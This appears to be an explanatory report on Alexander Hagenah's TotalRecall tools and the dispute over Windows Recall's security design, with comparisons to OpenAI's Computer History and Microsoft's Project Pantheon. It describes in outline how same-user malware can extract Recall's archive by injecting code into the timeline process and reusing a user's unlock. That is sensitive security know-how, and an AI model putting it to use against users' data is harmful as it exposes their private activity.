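# Alexander Hagenah on security and privacy by design in AI products

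## Windows Recall and Hagenah's 2024 warning about data stored on the device

Alexander Hagenah is a Zürich-based security researcher who has written two programs that extract data from Windows Recall, a Windows 11 feature that saves images of the screen every few seconds and makes them searchable with on-device AI. He published the first, TotalRecall, in June 2024, two weeks before Microsoft planned to release Recall. He published the second, TotalRecall Reloaded, in 2026, after Microsoft had redesigned the feature. Both tools are relevant to security by design, the practice of building protection into a product's architecture before release instead of adding it after criticism. They are also relevant to privacy by design, the practice of minimizing the personal data a product collects and the number of people and programs that can see it. Hagenah does not appear to have set out general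 principles on either subject. His known views are in tool documentation, posts and short remarks to reporters, nearly all of them about Recall.

CSO Online's *Microsoft's Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction* (2026) identifies Hagenah as executive director at SIX, which operates infrastructure for the Swiss and Spanish stock exchanges. A SIX profile from around 2022 describes a narrower role as head of cyber controls, leading a team that attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. Before joining SIX in May 2021, he spent many years at a German-British company that made espionage software for intelligence agencies and governments. He approached Recall as an attacker would, first asking what he could do with the data.

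### What Recall records

Microsoft announced Recall on May 20, 2024, as part of Copilot+ PCs, a new line of Windows 11 computers with a chip for running AI models locally. Release was set for June 18. As Microsoft described it then, Recall would take a snapshot every five seconds while the screen was changing. Each snapshot consists of a screen image and the text that Recall extracts from it by optical character recognition. The user can search these snapshots in ordinary language. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for a Korean restaurant that a friend once mentioned, and Recall shows the moment when its name was on the screen.

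In *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC* (2024), security researcher Kevin Beaumont described what Recall stored when he got it running before its release. He found nearly all the text a user had viewed, ordered by application, along with the websites visited and actions as small as minimizing a window. Recall skipped private browsing in Microsoft Edge but not in Google Chrome. It kept copies of chat messages even after a user deleted them or an app did so automatically. It also kept passwords, and in a separate post Beaumont quoted Microsoft's FAQ: "It will not hide information such as passwords or financial account numbers."

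Microsoft argued that Recall was private because the PC took, analyzed and stored the snapshots itself, and nothing went to the cloud. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted the journalist Zac Bowden's summary of the company's promises that it could not see the data, train its models on it or sell it to advertisers. Bowden believed all three promises, but noted that many users did not, or expected them to lapse.

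Those promises concern Microsoft's own conduct. Storing data locally protects well against a prying vendor or a break-in at the vendor's data center, but it does nothing about other software on the machine, which might worry a user just as much. Security engineers would say the two worries belong to different threat models, which define the attackers a design should stop and the abilities those attackers have. The critics of June 2024 were concerned about same-user malware, hostile software that runs with the ordinary rights of the logged-in user and needs no administrator rights.

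### TotalRecall

The preview had very little protection against that attacker. Recall saved the extracted text in the user's own folder as an SQLite database, a common format that keeps all its data in one ordinary file. Hagenah wrote in the documentation for his tool, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' copy of *TotalRecall* (2024), that the database was unencrypted and the screenshots were "simply saved in a folder on your PC".

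Accounts from that week differ on whether the images were encrypted. Help Net Security's *TotalRecall shows how easily data collected by Windows Recall can be stolen* (2024) describes them as encrypted and only the text as unencrypted. Disk encryption probably explains the difference. Copilot+ PCs encrypt the whole drive, and Windows unlocks it for whoever has logged in, so programs can read a file while the user is logged in even though it would be unreadable on a stolen laptop.

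TotalRecall copied the database and the images, searched the extracted text for terms its user chose, such as passwords or card details, and wrote a summary of the results. In a sample run included in Hagenah's documentation, Recall had captured 166 windows and 46 images on his test machine, and a search for "password" covering two days returned 32 results. A later version could also change the access permissions on Recall's files, and Hagenah thanked another researcher, James Forshaw, for that fix. Hagenah called the work "very basic SQLite parsing". Such a simple tool could work only because Recall's design put no difficult obstacles in its way.

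Copilot+ PCs had not yet shipped, so Hagenah tested a preview of Recall on a machine in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, using a kit that other enthusiasts had released. On June 8 he added a note that much of what he described would probably change before the final release. TotalRecall is therefore good evidence about the design Microsoft was preparing to ship that month, but no evidence about later versions.

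Hagenah told Help Net Security that he started out of curiosity about whether he could abuse the feature and whether it would be safe for him to use. He decided it was not safe, and published because he thought the public "should know it can be dangerous." The tool was a proof of concept, written only to show that an attack works, and he had no plans to develop it further. He said he was "super curious about what MS will do" before the launch.

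In May 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told all staff in writing that whenever security conflicted with another priority, the answer was to "do security". Hagenah quoted this instruction in the documentation and added, "So, do they? Not quite." He then described the unencrypted database. This contrast between Microsoft's stated priority and the way Recall stored data is the closest he came in his 2024 writing to a general complaint about how Microsoft designs its products.

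GeekWire (2026) dates a LinkedIn post by Hagenah about Recall's weaknesses to April 2025, but he probably wrote it in June 2024. The article quotes him as saying that TotalRecall could extract everything Recall had captured, with "nothing encrypted, no rocket science needed". Hagenah released the tool on June 4, 2024, and its documentation uses the same "rocket science" phrase about the same unencrypted files. By April 2025 Microsoft had encrypted the database, so "nothing encrypted" would have been false. The quotation is best read as a comment on the preview.

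### Why data on the device is still exposed

An attack surface is all the places where an attacker could try to get at a system or its data. Recall enlarged it by gathering material that had been scattered across dozens of programs, or never saved at all, into one searchable place. Willison noted on June 1, 2024, that malware could now go after a single file. Hagenah did not make this argument at length but pointed readers to Beaumont's question-and-answer list, which he called "spot-on". The reasoning that follows is therefore Beaumont's, with Hagenah's general endorsement.

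Beaumont wrote that encrypting a disk helps when somebody steals the laptop, but criminal hackers do not usually work that way. They use infostealers, programs that automatically collect saved passwords and similar valuables from the victim's machine, which criminals then sell in bulk. An infostealer runs while the user is logged in, when Windows decrypts files for any program that asks. Adapting one to collect Recall's database would be easy. Beaumont also said he could show a second user account on the same PC reading the database, which contradicted Microsoft's assurance that only the owner could.

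Beaumont then tried this with an off-the-shelf infostealer on a machine protected by Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's security product for businesses. Defender detected the program, but its automated remediation, the step that removes a threat, took more than ten minutes to begin, and by then his Recall data was "already long gone". This was one trial of one security product, so the ten minutes should not be taken as typical. Still, a defense that reacts only after detecting the theft would have to be very fast. Beaumont found that several days of work took up about 90 kilobytes in the database, and he estimated that an attacker could steal several months of it within seconds over an average broadband connection.

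Recall can add to the harm an attacker does even on a PC that is already compromised. The usual objection is that an attacker who can run code on a PC already has control of it. Malware with the user's rights can indeed read documents and log keystrokes, and no feature can be safe on a thoroughly compromised machine. Beaumont answered that criminals work at scale and take whatever they can collect automatically, so it matters what data is already stored on the PC. Ordinary spyware records from the day of infection onward, while a program that copies Recall's database also gets the months before it, including messages that the user has since deleted. The harm also reaches people who never used Recall. If an employee looks up customers' records on a PC that runs it, Beaumont pointed out, those records end up in the database, and the company that holds the originals may never learn that they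 have leaked.

Marc-André Moreau, chief technology officer of the software company Devolutions, made the same argument in Dark Reading's *Microsoft Modifies 'Recall' AI Feature Amid Privacy, Security Failings* (2024). He thought Microsoft had assumed that people would be content as long as nothing was uploaded, but said nobody would install a keylogger, a program that records everything typed, "just because the files are stored locally". Moreau's company makes a program that stores passwords for remote connections. He displayed one of those passwords on a test machine with Recall switched on and later found it in the database as text, next to the screenshot that showed it.

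The comparison to a keylogger describes the data Recall creates well, because a file full of passwords is just as useful to a thief whatever the reason for creating it. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since people normally get keyloggers against their will and Recall is meant to help its user.

Moreau also found no way to keep his program out of Recall by default. The messaging app Signal had the same problem a year later and resorted to the kind of copy protection that stops people from recording films to hide its window from Recall. Software makers who had never chosen to take part in Recall had to protect their users from it.

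### Did Microsoft rush?

Several critics also questioned the decisions behind Recall's design. Moreau said that an AI model could easily have picked out sensitive data in a screenshot, and that the new PCs had a chip made for running such models. He told Dark Reading that Microsoft "didn't even try" to do this and was "too eager to ship". Nate Nelson, who wrote the article, added that Recall reminded some critics of other AI products rushed to market. Beaumont wrote that the work "hasn't been done properly", urged Microsoft to withdraw the feature and rework it, and called for a review of the internal decisions behind it.

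Hagenah is not known to have accused Microsoft of rushing Recall, so there is no basis for adding him to this list. His "Not quite" is about whether the company put security first, which is a related but different charge, because a company can take its time and still rank security second. In his remark to Help Net Security about the weeks before launch, he was curious about what Microsoft would do and did not complain about the schedule.

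The sequence of events supports the charge fairly well. Microsoft had set a release date for a product that kept its most sensitive data in plain text, and it promised encryption only after outsiders had shown the problem, eleven days before the release. Moreau doubted that the company could add the new protections in time. "I'm in software, things don't happen that fast," he said, and within days Microsoft had dropped the date. It is still unclear why Microsoft chose the first design. The company may have been rushed, or it may have sincerely believed that local storage was protection enough, which is how Moreau described its thinking. The second explanation is arguably more worrying for product design, because more time would not have fixed the problem.

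### From the preview to the opt-in release

Microsoft announced three changes to Recall on June 7, 2024. It would be off unless the user turned it on. Turning it on would require enrollment in Windows Hello, the Windows sign-in system that recognizes a face or fingerprint, and the user would have to prove their presence again to search the archive. The data would be encrypted and could be opened only after that check. Willison called the reversal "a very good call" and noted that the new encryption went beyond the existing disk encryption.

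The three changes work best together. Leaving Recall off by default protects people who never wanted it, but it doesn't stop an attacker from quietly turning it on, as Beaumont had warned could happen. Requiring a face or fingerprint makes it harder to turn Recall on unnoticed. Encryption tied to the same check was the change that directly addressed TotalRecall, because a copied file would no longer be readable.

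On June 13 Microsoft went further and removed Recall from the launch. The feature would go first to the Windows Insider program, whose members test unfinished versions of Windows. In a statement that Spyglass (2024) reproduced, the company said it wanted Recall to meet its "high standards for quality and security". iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* (2026) connects the delay to Hagenah's findings. He certainly contributed, but it is hard to say how much, because Beaumont had published before him and Moreau's test supported the same conclusion.

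In September 2024, Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* described a rebuilt design that keeps the encryption keys inside a VBS enclave, a region of memory isolated by virtualization that other programs and administrators cannot read. Users of Copilot+ PCs began to receive Recall as an opt-in feature in April 2025. GeekWire reports that on April 14 the University of Pennsylvania's information security office "strongly urged" its Windows administrators to disable the version then available, citing both legal and security problems.

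By then the stored data was encrypted, which resolved the specific complaint of June 2024. Hagenah's next tool, in 2026, collected the data after Recall had decrypted it for display. Microsoft declined to classify this as a vulnerability. Fewer than 10 percent of Windows 11 PCs could run Recall in April 2026, according to GeekWire, but FinanzNachrichten reported in *Windows 11: Microsoft arbeitet an neuer Recall-Funktion* (2026) that Microsoft apparently plans a wider rollout of a modified version.

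### Computer History and Project Pantheon

Two products from the second half of 2026 raise the question of local storage again, and they handle it very differently. OpenAI released the first, Computer History, in August. It is an optional part of the ChatGPT app for macOS that keeps a timeline of the user's activity so that the assistant can pick up an interrupted task or summarize the day. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* that it records clicks, keystrokes and switches between apps, and stores the resulting memory files unencrypted. The term "keylogger", which Moreau used figuratively, therefore applies literally to a mainstream AI product.

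OpenAI had learned some of the lessons of Recall. According to WinFuture's *ChatGPT macht auf Windows Recall* (2026), the feature is off by default and gathers text through the Mac's accessibility functions without taking screenshots. It replaces an earlier preview, Chronicle, that did capture the screen. It ignores private browser tabs, and users choose which apps it may monitor. They can also exclude websites, pause the recording or delete the history. These controls limit what is recorded, but they leave the stored record as exposed as Recall's was in the 2024 preview.

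OpenAI itself warns that other programs running under the same macOS account may be able to read the memory files, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT's new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity* (2026). Malware running under the user's own account was also the threat in the Recall dispute. OpenAI is more candid about it than Microsoft was in May 2024, but it leaves the user to manage a risk that encryption tied to a sign-in check would have reduced. Computer History also gives up part of Recall's original advantage of keeping data on the device, because OpenAI processes the event files on its servers to write the summaries. WinFuture reports that those files are deleted within 48 hours.

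Microsoft's own experiment, Project Pantheon, instead limits how much data it collects. The project, also tested under the name Context Vault, came to light in October 2026 through an unlisted entry in the Microsoft Store. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, describes an app that saves only what the user selects, such as a web page, a file or copied text, and lets the user search the collection with AI. Because it does not record the screen in the background, a password that appears briefly is not saved unless the user saves it, and malware that reached the archive would find much less data. The app is less convenient than Recall, whose appeal was that users did not have to decide in advance what they would want to find later.

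The app collects less data, but it could still fail to protect what it keeps. The tested version can send material to AI models in the cloud, and it includes a connection that could let outside AI tools, such as Claude and Cursor, read the saved items. Every such connection adds to the attack surface. Microsoft has reportedly considered encryption, Windows Hello protection and separate permissions for each app, but it has not confirmed any of these or announced the product.

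Hagenah has made no known public comment on Computer History or Project Pantheon. His 2024 objection to an unencrypted database applies almost word for word to OpenAI's memory files, but that is an inference from what he wrote about Recall. His view of Pantheon is harder to infer, because in 2024 he criticized how Recall stored its data and did not propose that it collect less.

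## Hagenah's 2026 finding: decrypted data loses its protection on the way to the screen

The redesigned Recall, which Microsoft described in September 2024, encrypts its snapshots but has to decrypt them to show them to the user. TotalRecall Reloaded, which Hagenah published in April 2026, collects the data at that point.

### From capture to unlocking

Recall's first protection is to leave some data out, because attackers can't steal from Recall what it never saved. It never saves private browsing in supported browsers, and users can exclude other websites and apps. A filter, on by default, is meant to leave out passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers, but it misses some sensitive information. When The Register tested it in August 2025, Recall left out a bank account's number but saved the screens showing the balance and deposits, according to The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows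 Recall After a Security Disaster*.

According to The Cyber Express, the remaining data includes app names, web addresses, the position of every word on the screen, the names of people and places, and AI-written descriptions of what the user was doing. Recall keeps this data for 90 days by default. TechSpot quotes Hagenah as calling the result "a comprehensive behavioral profile of everything you do on your computer."

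Recall then encrypts each snapshot with its own key. It also encrypts the search index, because the index represents text and images as numbers that can reveal their contents. A program that only copies the database, as the first TotalRecall did, now gets nothing readable.

The keys depend on a security chip in the PC and on the user's Windows Hello identity, so another person with an account on the same PC cannot use them. David Weston, a vice president for security at Microsoft, said in a 2024 Windows Central article, "The user has to be present to decrypt anything."

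The VBS enclave decrypts and searches the data, and not even the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, can read inside it. This isolation is the strongest protection in the design because it should hold even when an attacker controls almost everything else on the PC. Microsoft treats the enclave as a full security boundary in its criteria for deciding which Windows flaws to patch, but the criteria exclude data that the enclave has "explicitly shared" with code outside it.

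The user opens the archive with the Windows Hello check, or with a PIN if the sensor fails. The authorization expires after a while, and Recall limits how quickly a program can send it requests. These measures keep out a colleague who sits down at an unlocked PC and malware that requests data when nobody has opened Recall. Microsoft wrote that the expiry also restricts malware trying to "ride along" with a genuine unlock.

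### Where the protection stops

After the user unlocks Recall, the enclave returns the requested data to a background program called the Snapshot Service. Windows runs this service, like antivirus software, as a protected process, whose memory ordinary programs can't easily access. The decrypted images and text then go to AIXHost.exe, the ordinary Windows process that displays the Recall timeline.

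Neowin quotes Hagenah as saying that AIXHost.exe has "no PPL, no AppContainer, no code integrity enforcement". PPL, or Protected Process Light, is the kind of protection just described. Code integrity enforcement stops a process from loading code that lacks an approved signature. AppContainer is a sandbox, and its absence probably matters less here, because Microsoft's criteria describe it as protecting the rest of the PC from the program inside it. Without PPL and code integrity enforcement, a malicious program with the user's ordinary rights can run its own code inside AIXHost.exe.

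Hagenah criticized only this stage. He told CSO Online that the cryptography and the enclave were "genuinely well done", and he called the enclave "rock solid". PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* quotes him as saying that the problem "isn't the crypto, the enclave, the authentication, or the PPL". He meant that Microsoft had built good protections but then sent the decrypted content to a process without them.

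He told The Verge that "the vault is real, but the trust boundary ends too early." A trust boundary is the line beyond which data is no longer protected from untrusted code. In Recall, that line runs just before AIXHost.exe. Microsoft drew it in the same place, writing in a 2024 post that Recall's user interface sits outside the enclave and is "untrusted". Hagenah objects that months of private data cross the boundary in readable form.

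In the tool's documentation, Hagenah wrote, "The vault door is titanium. The wall next to it is drywall." The comparison conveys how uneven the protection is, but it makes the attack sound easier than it is, because a burglar can break through drywall at any time, while most of Recall's archive stays out of reach until the user unlocks it. Another line of his, which gave Windows Central's *The vault is solid, the delivery truck is not* its title, is more accurate, because the data is exposed only after it leaves the vault.

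### What TotalRecall Reloaded showed

The tool runs in a standard user account and works without breaking the encryption or faking a fingerprint. It can wait until the user opens Recall and passes the Windows Hello check, or it can trigger the check itself. A prompt triggered by the tool is real, as Tech Brew's *Is it time to recall Windows 11?* (2026) explains, so even a careful user would notice nothing wrong except that they hadn't requested it. Once the user approves, the tool's code inside AIXHost.exe requests the data from Recall through the same interfaces the timeline uses.

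If a person opens Recall to find one web page, an attacker running the tool could use that unlock to copy the whole archive. According to The Cyber Express, Recall does not check which code inside AIXHost.exe is making a request, so it responds to requests from malware as it would to requests from the timeline.

Weston's statement about presence remains true throughout such an attack, because the user is at the computer and has just looked into the camera. But Microsoft's design principles also said that users would be "present and intentional" in their use of Recall. A fingerprint is good evidence that the owner is at the keyboard but much weaker evidence of what the owner intends, and the user in this example never meant to export three months of snapshots.

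Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft's Defender security software, described the general problem on his personal blog more than four months before Microsoft announced Recall. His post, text/plain's *The Blind Doorkeeper Problem, or, Why Enclaves are Tricky* (2024), imagines a doorkeeper who wears the only key to an apartment around his neck. Nobody can steal the key, but the doorkeeper hasn't been told whom to let in, so he opens the door for anyone who asks. An enclave can likewise keep a key secret and still decrypt messages for malware. Recall improves on this by asking for the owner's fingerprint before it decrypts anything, but after that, other programs running at the time can get the decrypted data too.

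Hagenah told CSO Online that an attacker needs only code running under the user's account and a way to reuse the authorized session. He thought this was a lower bar than people would expect from Microsoft's security messaging. He accepted that the scale of the risk is limited for now, because Recall is opt-in and runs on few PCs. He considered targeted surveillance the realistic danger.

The published details come from Hagenah's own test on one build of Windows 11, so other versions may behave differently. Beaumont provided some independent support on March 11, 2026, when he wrote after separate tests that "you can just read the database as a user process", and that no security software had raised an alert. Beaumont did not explain his method in the short post, so it supports Hagenah's conclusion that malware running as the same user can get the data, but cannot confirm that AIXHost.exe is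 the only way.

### What needs no unlock

Hagenah also found a few things that a program can do without any Windows Hello check:

- It can fetch the most recent snapshot at full resolution, through a function meant for small preview images. Some reports speak of several snapshots.
- It can read some metadata, such as where Recall stores its files, how large the database is and how many captures it holds.
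- It can delete the entire history.

The first two add little to what malware running under the user's account can already do, since it can usually take its own screenshots. But they contradict Microsoft's statement that snapshots are available only after authentication. Deletion tells the attacker nothing, but the user loses the archive. iTnews points out that it could also hinder a forensic investigation by removing history that might have shown what happened on the PC.

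These gaps look more like oversights than deliberate choices. The Cyber Express reports that some of Recall's functions refuse an unauthorized request while other versions of the same functions return the data. Microsoft could fix this by requiring an unlock everywhere, without changing how Recall displays anything. Neither remedy Hagenah described to CSO Online would close these gaps, because both concern the data that Recall releases after an unlock.

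### The short-term remedy

Hagenah's first proposal is to give AIXHost.exe stronger code integrity and process protections. He called this "fairly straightforward" and said it would block the technique he demonstrated and "materially raise the bar".

The first half of that claim is well supported. His tool depends on injecting outside code into AIXHost.exe. Process protection would stop an ordinary program from tampering with the process, and code integrity enforcement would stop the process from loading an unsigned library. Either should defeat the tool as published, and using both would make it harder for an attacker to adapt.

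"Raise the bar" is also a fair description, because the remedy would have significant limits. Under Microsoft's criteria, PPL is meant to keep out programs without administrator rights. An attacker with those rights might still reach the decrypted data in AIXHost.exe, although the enclave would still protect the rest. The criteria also class PPL and Code Integrity Guard, a Windows feature that blocks improperly signed libraries, as "defense-in-depth", which means extra layers that Microsoft does not promise to patch if someone finds a way around them.

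Recall would also have to refuse the same requests from every program other than AIXHost.exe. Otherwise malware could ask from somewhere else.

Locking down AIXHost.exe could also interfere with accessibility utilities and security tools, which Lawrence notes sometimes insert code into other programs for good reasons. A blind user who relies on such a tool might find the timeline harder to use. Microsoft would need to test for this, but it is an ordinary engineering problem and a weak reason to leave the process unprotected.

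Microsoft does not consider the behavior a vulnerability and is not known to have made the change. The BL:UF still described AIXHost.exe as unprotected in late September 2026, but it was summarizing earlier reports and had not tested the program itself.

### The durable remedy

The second proposal is to change where the decrypted data goes. Hagenah told CSO Online that Microsoft could draw the timeline inside a protected process or adopt "a compositing model where raw data never leaves the trust boundary". He considers this the only proper way to prevent the whole class of attack.

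The first version is close to the short-term remedy, because if Microsoft made AIXHost.exe a protected process, the timeline would already be drawn inside one. Hagenah does not explain the difference in his known remarks. He may have meant a small program built only to display snapshots, which would be easier to defend than a general interface process with protections added later. Such a program would be safer against same-user malware, but if it relied on PPL, it would have the same limits against an administrator.

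Compositing changes more. Windows normally builds the picture on the monitor by combining the output of many programs. Under this model, a protected component would prepare the finished image of a snapshot and pass it to the part of Windows that assembles the screen. AIXHost.exe would control the image's position and size but would never hold the image or its text. Copy-protected films already reach the screen in roughly this way. Malware inside AIXHost.exe would then find no snapshot content there, and would gain very little by prompting the user for an unlock.

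Malware could still capture anything shown on the screen, unless Windows also blocked screen capture for that window. But it could collect only the snapshots that appeared, which is much slower than copying an archive. A harder problem is that people want to take things out of Recall. When they copy a sentence or reopen the document that a snapshot shows, information passes to an ordinary program. Microsoft would have to limit each transfer to the item the user picked, or attackers would use it to get the rest.

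Hagenah said the durable remedy was "a bigger effort" and did not elaborate, but Lawrence's post suggests why. Microsoft cannot simply move the timeline into the enclave, because code there cannot show a user interface and can call very few outside functions, most of them for cryptography. Having the enclave check that the program requesting data is genuine does not work well either, because it would have to inspect all of that program's code, and an attacker could change the code just after the inspection. Microsoft would therefore need a new protected component between the enclave and the screen, and would have to rework searching, scrolling and text selection to work without AIXHost.exe having the data.

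Hagenah considers a fix technically feasible and describes a change to how one feature displays its data. PC Gamer's suggestion that a full fix would probably mean overhauling the foundations of Windows therefore seems too pessimistic.

### Protecting data while it is in use

Both remedies follow from a rule that Hagenah stated about Recall. He told CSO Online that as long as decrypted content reaches a process that same-user code can access, "someone will find a way in." A product therefore has to protect data while people are using it as well as while it is stored. Even strong encryption in storage doesn't keep the archive safe if a poorly protected program later receives it in readable form.

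Most desktop software would fail the rule if it were applied strictly. An email program also shows private messages in an ordinary process, and few people would call that a design failure. The rule is most persuasive where one unlock exposes a lot of data at once, as it does in Recall. Recall could therefore release only the few snapshots the user is viewing and require another check before releasing more, though Hagenah is not known to have proposed this. Malware that exploited an unlock would still get some data, but it could no longer get three months of snapshots after a single fingerprint check.

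## The dispute with Microsoft over which attacks Recall should stop

Before he published anything, Hagenah sent his findings to the Microsoft Security Response Center, the team that handles reports of flaws in the company's products. His report, sent on March 6, 2026, included his full source code and instructions for building the tool. According to iTnews, Microsoft opened a case nine days later and closed it on April 3. It had decided the behavior was not a vulnerability, and Hagenah released TotalRecall Reloaded that month. In a LinkedIn post quoted by CSO Online, he wrote, "Microsoft says this is by design. That worries me."

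The two sides agree on most of the facts. Microsoft had the code, and in its known replies it does not deny that the tool extracts the data. They disagree about whether Recall was ever supposed to prevent that extraction.

### Microsoft's defense

Microsoft told Hagenah that what he had observed "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall." David Weston, the Microsoft security executive, publicly thanked him for reporting it responsibly. In a statement reproduced by PC Gamer, Weston said the tool's access to the data was "consistent with intended protections and existing controls" and was not "a bypass of a security boundary or unauthorized access to data."

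Under Microsoft's criteria, the enclave is a security boundary. Hagenah's tool never crosses it, because the tool collects data that the enclave has already released, so the first half of Weston's claim is correct by Microsoft's definitions. The second half depends on what the user authorized. Microsoft treats the Windows Hello check as opening Recall to any program running in the user's session, but a user would probably say they had opened it only for themselves.

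Weston also pointed to the timeout on each unlock and to "anti-hammering" protection, the limit on rapid requests.

Microsoft's position also rests on how Windows normally works. Tech Brew explains that Windows intentionally lets processes interact, as antivirus software must. *Recall* (2024), from the security blog threedots.ovh, traces this to a convention from Unix, an older family of operating systems, which separates users from one another but does not separate one user's programs. Any program a person runs can reach all of that person's data, even data it doesn't need. PC Gamer concluded that TotalRecall Reloaded does not force Windows to do anything it doesn't already do.

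The most forceful defense of Microsoft from outside the company came in Thurrott's *Microsoft Denies a New Recall Security Vulnerability Claim*, which says Microsoft "correctly disagrees" with Hagenah because Recall works as described and anyone worried about it can leave it off. Thurrott also objects that Hagenah doesn't mention that Recall sends none of its data off the PC. That is true of Recall, but malware that has copied the data can send it anywhere. Thurrott's summary of the attack understates the protection in Microsoft's design by suggesting that signing in to Windows is enough to expose the data. The tool also needs the separate Windows Hello check to get most of the archive.

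Thurrott goes further and alleges that Hagenah took Recall from prerelease builds, removed its protections, and "fraudulently claimed" in 2024 that it was a security nightmare. This accusation is hard to support because Beaumont and Moreau also found readable data in the preview, and Microsoft announced the encryption only after their findings and Hagenah's.

### What Microsoft wrote in 2024

Hagenah's reply relies on one sentence in Microsoft's September 2024 post about the redesign. Microsoft wrote that making authorization expire "restricts attempts by latent malware trying to 'ride along'" with a user's authentication and steal data. Latent malware is hostile software already on the PC, waiting for an opportunity. Hagenah wrote that when somebody uses Recall normally, his tool "silently holds the door open behind you" and then extracts everything Recall has captured. He called this "precisely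 the scenario Microsoft's architecture is supposed to restrict."

Microsoft quoted the same sentence to him in its defense. Both sides can use it because Microsoft wrote that Recall "restricts" such attempts, which is a weaker claim than saying it prevents them. The design does restrict them in one respect, because malware has to wait for an unlock or ask for one. But it hardly restricts how much the malware can take after an unlock, and most readers would have expected a measure against "riding along" to do that too.

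Other sentences in the post are just as carefully worded. Microsoft told Hagenah that processes outside the enclave "never directly receive access to snapshots or encryption keys." The full sentence in the post adds that they do receive data returned from the enclave after authorization. Hagenah's tool uses that returned data, so the full sentence supports Microsoft's claim that it had documented the behavior. But the word "directly" is little reassurance, because the returned data includes the pictures and text an attacker wants.

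One of the post's four design principles is much harder to reconcile with the tool. Microsoft wrote that the only information to leave the enclave is what "is requested by the user when actively using Recall." Data that malware requests during an unlock does not fit that description. Microsoft could reply that a program running under the user's account makes requests on the user's behalf, which is how Windows treats it, but few readers would have taken "the user" to include malware. Hagenah is not known to have cited this sentence, although it supports him better than the one about riding along. The post's closing commitment to security "against even the most sophisticated attacks" would also cover his tool, which is not especially sophisticated.

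Microsoft is therefore right that it never promised to stop this attack outright and that it had described the user interface as untrusted, but Hagenah is also right that the post made Recall seem safer than its design justified. The weakness remains even though Microsoft documented it, and few Recall users will read a post about enclaves.

### The timeout

The expiry of the authorization matters a great deal to Microsoft's case because the company credits it with restricting malware that rides along. Hagenah says it does not work as intended. According to TechSpot, he said his tool could get around the timeout by repeatedly sending requests to the database.

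He may mean that each request restarts the countdown, as moving the mouse keeps a screen from locking. If so, malware could keep a session open long after the user had finished with Recall. A time limit counted from the unlock would not have this weakness. Microsoft is not known to have answered the point, and nobody appears to have published an independent test of it, so it remains Hagenah's claim about the build he examined.

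Even a timeout that nobody could extend would help only if copying the archive took longer than the authorization lasted. Images take a while to copy, but Beaumont's 2024 measurements suggest that a thief could copy the text very quickly.

### A disagreement about the threat model

The argument over wording reflects a disagreement about the threat model. Hagenah is not known to have used that term in the dispute. He talks about where the trust boundary ends, which is the same problem considered from the side of the data. His complaint makes sense only if Recall should protect the archive from malware running as the user, including while the user has the archive open, and Microsoft's answer only if Recall doesn't have to stop such malware once the user has authenticated.

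Microsoft included same-user malware in Recall's threat model, though most desktop software leaves it out. In its 2024 post, Microsoft names latent malware as a threat, describes measures to limit "malicious queries" and says the Snapshot Service is a protected process. None of this would be needed if every program the user runs were trustworthy. Because Microsoft set out to defend Recall against this attacker, it is harder for Microsoft to argue that the same attacker is out of scope at the last step before data reaches the screen, where its protections end.

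Although Windows is generally open, Microsoft could restrict access to the Recall timeline without changing how every other program behaves. Windows already makes exceptions for antivirus software and copy-protected video. Threedots.ovh pointed out in June 2024 that macOS has System Integrity Protection, which keeps even administrators out of certain folders and restricts tampering with signed programs. Researchers have found several ways around it over the years, but the blog describes it as generally effective.

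### Could malware simply take its own screenshots?

The best argument for Microsoft's position, which Beaumont answered in 2024, is that malware running as the user is already a disaster. Such malware can take its own screenshots without Recall, and if Recall gives the attacker nothing new, guarding its last step is wasted effort.

Threedots.ovh asked whether Recall was a fundamental change or only a change in degree. The blog considered an attacker with administrator rights, who is more powerful than the one in Hagenah's test, and concluded that Recall would give even that attacker more than they could otherwise collect. Browser caches expire and miss some pages, whereas Recall records methodically. Recall also breaks the old assumption that a computer records the screen only when somebody tells it to.

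Recall's stored snapshots could give malware many more images than it could capture itself. According to Make Tech Easier, Recall takes one snapshot every five seconds. At that rate, a person who uses the PC for eight hours a day would generate at most 5,760 snapshots a day, or 172,800 in 30 days. Suppose malware arrives the next day and security software removes it after two hours. The malware could take 1,440 screenshots of its own at the same rate. If the user opened Recall during those two hours, it could also try to copy up to 172,800 older snapshots, 120 times as many.

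The real number would be much lower, because screens often stay still while people read and Recall leaves some material out. But 30 days is a cautious assumption. Microsoft's *Manage your Recall snapshots and disk space* lists it as the shortest limit a user can choose, followed by 60, 90 and 180 days and unlimited storage. With the default of 90 days, the maximum would be 518,400 snapshots. Recall also limits disk space, to 150 GB by default on PCs with at least a terabyte of storage, and deletes the oldest snapshots first when it runs out of room.

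But if the malware goes unnoticed for months, it could build an archive of its own, and the extra material in Recall would be a smaller share of the total. The objection is therefore strongest when the attacker has been spying on the PC for a long time. It is weakest when an infostealer grabs what it can and leaves, because Recall's archive could give it months of the user's activity instead of a few hours.

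Users can shorten the retention period themselves. Someone who mostly uses Recall to find last week's web pages loses little by choosing 30 days, and a thief would then get about a third as much data as under the default.

### How serious is the risk?

Hagenah accepts that opt-in use and limited hardware keep the exposure small for now, but he told CSO Online that the attack was "absolutely realistic" for "targeted abuse, surveillance, or high-value user collection." The distinction is sensible, because a criminal who infects PCs at random will rarely find Recall switched on, while someone who wants to know what a particular lawyer or executive has been reading needs it on only one machine. Hagenah was judging what attackers could do, and he cited no case of anyone doing it.

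Beaumont's separate test supports part of this assessment. He posted his result five days after Hagenah's private report and before the tool was public. The BL:UF describes the result as confirmation of Hagenah's technique, which goes too far because Beaumont did not describe his method. The security software in his test raised no alert, though he did not list the products he used. This matters to the dispute because people who consider same-user malware a problem for antivirus software, and not for Recall, are relying on antivirus software to detect it.

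Beaumont added that the database held "all manner of fields that aren't publicly disclosed" for tracking what the user does. Microsoft had disclosed some of the tracking in 2024, including window titles and how long each app was in use, and Beaumont did not name the additional fields. If he is right, the opt-in is a weaker defense than Thurrott suggests, because users cannot properly agree to a record without knowing what it contains.

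### Publishing a working tool

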